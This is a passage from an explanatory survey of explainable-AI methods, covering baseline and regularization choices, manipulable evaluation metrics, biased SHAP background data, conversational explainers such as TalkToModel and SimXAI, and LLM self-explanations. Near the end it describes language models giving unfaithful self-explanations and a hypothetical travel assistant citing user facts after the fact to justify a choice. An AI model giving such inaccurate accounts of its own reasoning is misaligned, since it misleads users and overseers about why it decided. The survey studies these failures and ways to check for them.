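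An advantage of using the nearest boundary point as the baseline is that the straight path from it to the input can't cross the boundary again, because any second crossing would be nearer to the input. A path from a more distant baseline may cross several times and mix gradients from different parts of the boundary.

Morasso and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data, including simulated brain images. In two dimensions, the boundary they found matched the one from an exact method. Every attribution was positive with the nearest baseline, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative attributions. The researchers treat the positive signs as a mark of reliability.

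Geometry guarantees those signs in simple cases, however, so they are weak evidence. Suppose a model's output depends on a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_i$. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to $w_i$, and the gradient is also proportional to $w_i$. Integrated gradients multiplies the two, so feature $i$'s share of the total is

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

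which can't be negative. Nor does it depend on the input. If the weights for income and debt are 3 and −4, every applicant gets 36% for income and 64% for debt, including one with no debt at all. The shares also depend on units. Recording income in thousands of pounds would multiply its weight by 1,000 and the squared weight by a million.

The rule shows how the applicant differs from the nearest borderline case, which is a reasonable comparison. But a loan officer who wants to compare the applicant with typical approved customers won't get that comparison, and may not realise that the system chose a different one.

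### A rule that avoids an expensive test

The data attribution methods described earlier, which trace a prediction back to training examples, can provide an example of a well-supported rule. Many of them invert a large matrix $F$ built from the training examples' gradients. To keep the inversion numerically stable, they add a small regularization constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $F$. In one case, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the quality score that Wang and colleagues used.

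That score measures how well the attributions predict what the model would do if someone retrained it on part of the data. Tuning $\lambda$ this way is expensive, since it can take hundreds of retrained models. Wang and colleagues derived a substitute that needs only the original model:

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output for a test example with respect to the model's parameters. The value of $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is so large that it swamps the differences within $F$, and it is lower when those differences dominate. The rule is to choose the $\lambda$ for which the average $\xi$ is nearest to 0.5.

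The rule was checked against the computationally intensive score in six combinations of data and model, with two attribution methods. The $\lambda$ it chose generally did much better than no regularization, and in many cases it was close to the best value. The theory explains why $\xi$ is relevant but doesn't single out 0.5, which came from experiments where 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

Each of these methods still leaves some choices to the designer:

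| Method | What it chooses | When | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Explainer and kernel width | Each input | Noise, copies, top features, tie margin |
| OptiLIME | Kernel width | Each input | Target fit, length of the search |
| PnPXAI | Settings of every explainer | Once per dataset | Score, values to try |
| o-MEGA | Explainer and its settings | Once per dataset | Weights, search algorithm, number of trials, seed |
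| Boundary rule | Baseline | Each input | Precision, pool of examples, step size, feature scales |
| Rule for $\lambda$ | Regularization | Once per model | Values to try, test examples, the target of 0.5 |

### Scores have settings too

Wang and colleagues could test their shortcut because their field has a widely used, though resource-intensive, measure of success. Feature attribution has no such measure. Tětková and colleagues found that the ranking of explainers on their grain photographs changed with the metric. Since no single metric measures overall quality, they conclude that "automatic hyperparameter tuning is not possible for explanations".

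PnPXAI and o-MEGA tune explainers automatically, but they tune them to a score that somebody picked. As a fallback for people with little time to evaluate explainers, Tětková and colleagues suggest putting the maps from several explainers on a common scale and averaging them. On many of their metrics, the average did better than an explainer chosen at random, but it is harder to interpret because the explainers measure different things.

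Picking a score doesn't end the problem, because scores have settings of their own. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied tests that replace the most important pixels first and track how fast the model's confidence falls. Such a test needs at least three settings, such as how many pixels to replace at a time and what to replace them with. On a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement changed the winner (lower is better):

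| Explainer | Replaced with random noise | Replaced with a blurred version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards through a network, one layer at a time. Both replacements are common in published research, so a reader would have no reason to object to either column of the table.

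Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of ordinary test settings for the ones that most favoured a given explainer. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three explainers rank first, but on ImageNet photographs, saliency ranked first whichever explainer they tried to favour.

As a remedy, they rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient test, but it takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which combinations to include. It also may not produce a clear winner. Across all four datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation had an average rank of 0.29 and Kernel SHAP 0.31, on a scale where 0 is best, and the ranks varied between combinations by far more than this 0.02 difference.

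### Settings as a way to mislead

A company that explains its own model has an interest in the result. It could pick the explainer, test or background data that makes the model look best, and each choice might look reasonable on its own. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a biased choice of background data could cut the attribution of a sensitive feature, such as gender, by up to 90% without changing the model.

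Hiding settings from users makes it easier to bias explanations through the choice of background data, because a user who doesn't know the data exists can't ask where it came from. Repeatability doesn't prevent this, since a biased set of rows returns the same answer every time. An auditor needs to draw the background rows independently from the full data, or have someone neutral do it, because reproducing the company's figures from the company's own sample would reproduce any bias in that sample.

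A company can also limit its own freedom to pick settings by writing down the rule for choosing each one before it sees the explanations, applying that rule to every case, and storing the settings with each answer. An automatic rule helps if the company publishes it in advance, but a company that tries several and keeps the most flattering one has as much freedom as before.

### When to ask the user

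A designer can instead ask the user about some settings in plain words. A loan officer can't be expected to choose background data, but can answer "Compared with which applicants?" by picking from options such as everyone approved last year or people approved on a similar income.

If nobody specifies a comparison group, the software's default determines it. According to Laberge and colleagues, some explainers in the SHAP library draw 100 rows at random from any dataset with more than 100. If a programmer passes in the training data, the comparison group will include people whom the lender refused, but the loan officer will probably assume that it contains only successful applicants.

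Asking the user is worthwhile only when the options lead to different answers, which the system can check first. In the loan example, income is the main reason for the low score compared with the comfortable customer, but it contributes nothing compared with an approved customer on the same income. With only two comparisons, the system doesn't need to ask, because it can report both: "Your income counted most against you compared with a well-off customer. Compared with an approved customer on your income, the difference was your debt." If income had been the main reason in both comparisons, reporting one would have been enough.

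With more options, the system can start from a default, name it in the answer and let the user change it. Adding "compared with customers we approved last year" takes only a few words, and the officer then knows what the numbers mean. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledged that choosing a baseline takes mental effort. A default reduces that effort, because only users who care about the comparison need to think about it.

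The same approach doesn't work for computational settings, because the user has no preference about them, except perhaps how long to wait. Kernel width is harder to classify. It reflects a real choice between small and large changes, but it applies to all the features at once, and no everyday question corresponds to a width of 0.75. Querying the model directly is a better way to answer questions about a particular change.

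Sometimes the lender should fix the comparison group even though the user could understand the choice. For example, two applicants with the same record should get the same reasons in their refusal letters. An officer who can switch groups may also keep switching until she gets the answer she expected. This is harder to do unnoticed if there is a fixed default that the system always shows, especially if the system also logs every change.

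If the lender picks the comparison group, it can choose the one that makes its reasons for a refusal look best. An applicant challenging the refusal should therefore be able to request a different group and see both results. None of the systems described here has been tested to see whether applicants or loan officers would understand a question about comparison groups, or which group they would choose.

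## Keeping answers the same across a conversation

An explainer with fixed settings and saved explanations returns the same numbers whenever it gets the same query. But a dialogue system has to turn each sentence the user types into a query, then turn the explainer's numbers back into sentences. Either step can change the answer, even when the explainer is repeatable.

### A fixed grammar and template replies

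TalkToModel, the 2022 system that picks an explainer for each input, tightly controls both steps. A language model translates the user's question into a small programming language, with commands such as filtering the data, changing a value and listing the top features. The grammar of this language includes the names of the dataset's features. During translation, the system sets the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero, so the output is always a command the system can run. It then puts the result into a template written for that command.

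Templates always turn the same result into the same sentence, so the risk in rewording a question is that the system will translate it incorrectly. To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions and their correct translations for each of three datasets, then asked crowd workers to reword each question eight times. They discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. The table shows how often their best language model produced exactly the right translation.

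| Dataset | Rewordings tested | All | Combination of commands seen in training | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 200 | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 146 | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

These figures put a ceiling on one kind of inconsistency. If the language model translates a share $p$ of rewordings correctly, and a user asks one question in two wordings, the chance that exactly one translation is right is at most

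$$2p(1-p)$$

This comes to 46% for German Credit, 45% for COMPAS and 36% for diabetes. The real figures are probably lower, because some questions are easy or hard however they are worded, so two rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. If both fail in the same way, the user gets the same wrong answer twice. The formula leaves out cases where both fail in different ways.

Since every translation runs, a mistranslated question doesn't produce an error message. The user gets a fluent answer to a question she didn't ask.

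Follow-up questions carry a similar risk. TalkToModel handles them with two commands that retrieve the last filter and the last operation from the conversation. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and reported that the prediction had changed to diabetes. With glucose at 105, the model still predicted no diabetes. A user who skims the reply would be misled about glucose, even though the model and the explainer both worked correctly.

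### Language models that call explanation tools

SimXAI, the system Nguyen and colleagues propose, replaces the grammar and the templates with a single language model of 8 billion parameters. The model receives descriptions of 11 functions, such as one that finds the smallest change that would give a different prediction. For each message, it selects a function if one is needed and fills in the details from the message and the conversation so far. If a detail is missing, it prompts the user for it. The function computes the explanation, and the language model puts the result into words.

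SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of 462 single questions, and for 92.5% and 96% of questions in two small sets of long artificial dialogues. This measure ignores the details passed to the function, so it is easier to satisfy than TalkToModel's exact match. Using 71 questions from the same dialogues, Nguyen and colleagues also found that replies were faithful to the function's output 93.6% of the time for a model that classifies sentiment and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, about one answer in eight has at least one of them.

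Even so, users did much better with SimXAI. Thirty people without specialist training answered questions about a diabetes model using both TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI as its front end and the same model, data and explainers. Excluding questions they marked as impossible to answer, participants got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. With SimXAI they needed half as many turns per correct answer, and 24 of the 30 preferred it. In TalkToModel's own study, healthcare workers got 91.8% of the questions they completed right, but the questions were different, and some in the newer study depended on earlier turns. Templates that give perfectly repeatable answers are little help when those answers are to the wrong question. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat any queries, so it isn't known how often SimXAI gives the same answer twice.

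Answers can also seem to contradict each other because people read things into an explanation that it doesn't contain, a problem Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) address in *Explanation Navigator*. All nine people they interviewed tried to judge which feature mattered most from curves showing how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies, but the slope of such a curve can't show this. One participant called it "very confusing" that the feature ranking for all applicants differed from the ranking for one, although both rankings were right. A conversation can therefore look inconsistent just because successive answers come from different explainers.

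Their system has four parts:

1. A knowledge base records what each explainer is for, how it works and what nobody can infer from it.
2. A language model works out what the user wants to know, compares this with the explanation on the screen, and picks a better explainer if necessary.
3. Ordinary program code runs the explainer.
4. A language model writes the reply. If the explanation on the screen can't answer the question, the reply says why before presenting one that can.

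Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation, some could also use a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and some used the full system. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often participants recognised that an explanation lacked the information needed to answer a question.

| Explanation shown | No chatbot | Limits only | Full system |
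|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one feature | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full system helped participants a great deal, though they still missed more than a third of these questions. The second part, which chooses the explainer, is the weak point for a builder who wants consistent answers. Xuan and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1.0 and the reply writer at 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, so most of the randomness was in the choice of explainer. If an ambiguous question leads to an attribution 70% of the time and a curve 30% of the time, two identical requests will get different kinds of explanation 42% of the time. In a manual check of 100 queries, the system picked the right tool for 83. The check didn't cover whether the replies matched the tool's output.

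### Checking the reply before sending it

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows that a language model can make errors when it puts SHAP values into prose. In one narrative about a student, the model gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, reversed the sign of the attribution for weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of two features.

To correct unfaithful narratives, they use one language model to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative. A simple rule compares these with the SHAP table, and another language model revises the narrative to fix any mismatch. These steps repeat, and in the best setup, three rounds cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. The extraction can contain errors, so a cautious builder would use a template instead whenever a narrative still fails after the last round.

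A reply that matches the SHAP table can still misdescribe the model if the table itself is wrong. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) therefore test the reply against the model. Their method, FAX, splits a draft into separate claims and checks the doubtful ones with up to three calls to tools that query the model. For example, to check a claim that a game-playing model decided to make a stone pickaxe because it planned to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron and test whether the decision changes. It then drops or rewrites claims that fail.

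FAX was evaluated on 41 questions about models that play a survival game. Predictions were derived from each explanation and checked to see how many came true. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the same system without the checks and 0.18 for one that only asked the language model to reflect on its draft. More than half the predictions from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The outcome of each test is a fact about the model being explained, but a language model chooses which claims to make and test, so two runs can produce different explanations that both pass.

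### Language models that explain themselves

In the systems above, the language model is used to explain a separate model. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) is an early system in which one language model interprets the question, makes the prediction and explains it. The system can compute attributions from the model's internals or simply prompt the model for its reasons. The best of the five language models tested translated 88.24% of 119 questions correctly. The accuracy of a smaller one, Mistral 7B, fell from 84.87% to 71.43% when its output limit rose from 10 tokens (words or parts of words) to 20. Few users would suspect that such a setting affects which question the system answers.

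A self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model generates for its own output, is harder to make consistent than a Shapley value because it doesn't estimate a defined quantity that more samples would approximate better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that the same language model can produce different outputs and self-explanations for the same input on different runs. Asking for an explanation can also make the predictions less accurate, so the request may change the decision the user wanted to understand.

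Rewording the request can also change the explanation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether pairs of records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing, and which words had decided their answers. Across ten datasets and three styles of prompt, the self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Conventional explainers were more trustworthy but needed many more calls to the language model. Teofili and colleagues got explanations of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation by using self-explanations only to guide a conventional explainer's search.

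*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests a subtler change, in which the context sounds different but the model's working situation stays the same. Four language models rated how aversive their situation was before and after using a tool whose name suggested a reset. The average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. The ratings describe a supposed internal state rather than the reasons for a prediction, and the experiment doesn't cover a user who disputes an answer. Still, an explanation that changes with the framing is unlikely to stay the same when a user argues against it.

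*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) tested repetition on a related task by asking DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.921 for factual questions but 0.551 for questions requiring a justification. Some of that gap may come from harmless differences in wording, which also lower the similarity score.

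Self-explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped people predict how a language model would answer altered questions, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions. A lender could reasonably use self-explanations as a source of ideas to test, but not as the reasons in a refusal letter.

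### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model's output is often not repeatable, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

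Even with rounding, the sums would come out the same every time if the additions always happened in the same order. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server splits up the sums. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

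The resulting differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied between hardware setups. For one model on mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 0.003 in BF16, a common number format, and 0.0007 in FP16, which keeps more digits. If two candidate tokens, such as "income" and "debt", have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.399, a shift of 0.003 is enough to swap them. The user then gets a different reason, and every later token depends on that choice.

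When the temperature is above zero, the same numerical noise also affects the random draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. Answers to ambiguous questions are therefore more likely to change than answers to clear-cut ones.

Engineers can remove this noise with code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce identical output this way, though this has drawbacks, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the technique is starting to appear in serving software. A builder who rents a language model from another company depends on that company to use it. Even then, the output is only guaranteed to be identical if the input is, so a user who asks "Why was I refused?" and later "Why did you turn me down?"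 may get different answers.

### A procedure for the builder

A more dependable approach is to let the language model interpret questions but keep the answers somewhere else:

1. Translate each question into a command with every detail filled in, including the applicant, the decision and the comparison group.
2. Search for a saved answer by command, not by the wording of the question.
3. If there is none, run the explainer and save a record of the result and everything that produced it.
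4. Write the reply from the record, and check it against the record before sending it.
5. Restate the question in the reply, so that the user can spot a misunderstanding.

Searching by wording skips the translation, but it can match questions that mean different things. For example, the questions about glucose levels of 50 and 105 differ by only one number. When Slack and colleagues reused the translation of the most similar stored question, it was right for only 8% to 22% of rewordings.

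For the loan applicant from the earlier examples, a record might look like this:

| Item | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Command | Explain the score of application 1042 |
| Input | Income £30,000, debt £12,000 |
| Model and data | Model version 14, data as of 1 March |
| Comparison | Customer with income £45,000, debt £4,000 |
| Explainer | Exact Shapley values, software version 2.1 |
| Seed | None needed |
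| Result | Income −0.25, debt −0.15 |

The system can answer a question such as "And what came second?" from this record alone. For a question about another applicant, it needs to run a new calculation with the same comparison group and settings, so that any difference in the explanations comes from the applicants.

Some follow-up answers will seem to contradict the saved explanations. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to catch these cases in advance by treating an earlier explanation as a rule, applying it to the new input and comparing the result with the model's output. If the applicant asks about earning £45,000, the saved attribution of −0.25 suggests a score of 0.65, but the model gives 0.60. The system can explain that −0.25 was an average over two levels of debt, and that at her current debt the higher income adds 0.20.

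Dix and colleagues also consider forcing consistency by retraining the model to agree with past explanations or by using an old explanation to decide similar new cases. Either approach would make the explanations true by changing the decisions. A lender that did this would decide some applications with a rough approximation of its own model.

When the model or data really has changed, the system should tell the user. Suppose a lender used version 14 of its model to refuse an applicant in March and has since switched to version 15. If she asks why she was refused, the system should answer from the March record, which reflects version 14. If she asks about applying again, it should use version 15 and tell her that the model has changed. It should do so even if version 15 would also refuse her, because the reasons may be different. If the lender has corrected an error in her data, the system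 should tell her what was corrected.

The builder can test all this with paraphrases, comparing the resulting commands in pairs as in the earlier repeatability test. The final replies need the same test because a correct command can still produce a wrong reply.

### What may change with the listener

Repeating an answer word for word doesn't always help the user. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a student who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. She has misunderstood which term to isolate, and a human tutor would try another approach. In another scenario, a 72-year-old asks a health app why it raised a concern and gets a list of blood pressure readings and adherence scores. She finds the list confusing and never mentions it to her doctor. These cases are invented, not experimental, but they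 illustrate a real drawback of rigid templates.

A system can adapt its wording without changing its reasons, provided the builder decides in advance which is which.

| May change | Must match the record |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, tone and language | Features named and their values |
| Length and pace | Direction of each effect |
| Examples and analogies | Order of importance, including ties |
| Whether to show a chart | Comparison group and model version |

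A shorter answer may leave out features, but it must not rank a feature higher than it ranks in the record. If debt is tied with another feature in the record, "mainly your debt" is wrong even when the listener wants a simple answer. Rounding also needs care, because attributions of −0.101 and −0.099 look tied at two decimal places but ranked at three.

Adapting an explanation to the listener can also create false coherence. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that justifies its recommendation by recalling that the user has a child and likes the outdoors. The user can't tell whether those facts influenced the choice or whether the assistant picked them afterwards to justify it. A loan system could do the same by citing savings the applicant mentioned earlier, even though the model never used them. Checking each stated reason against a record of what the model used would catch this.
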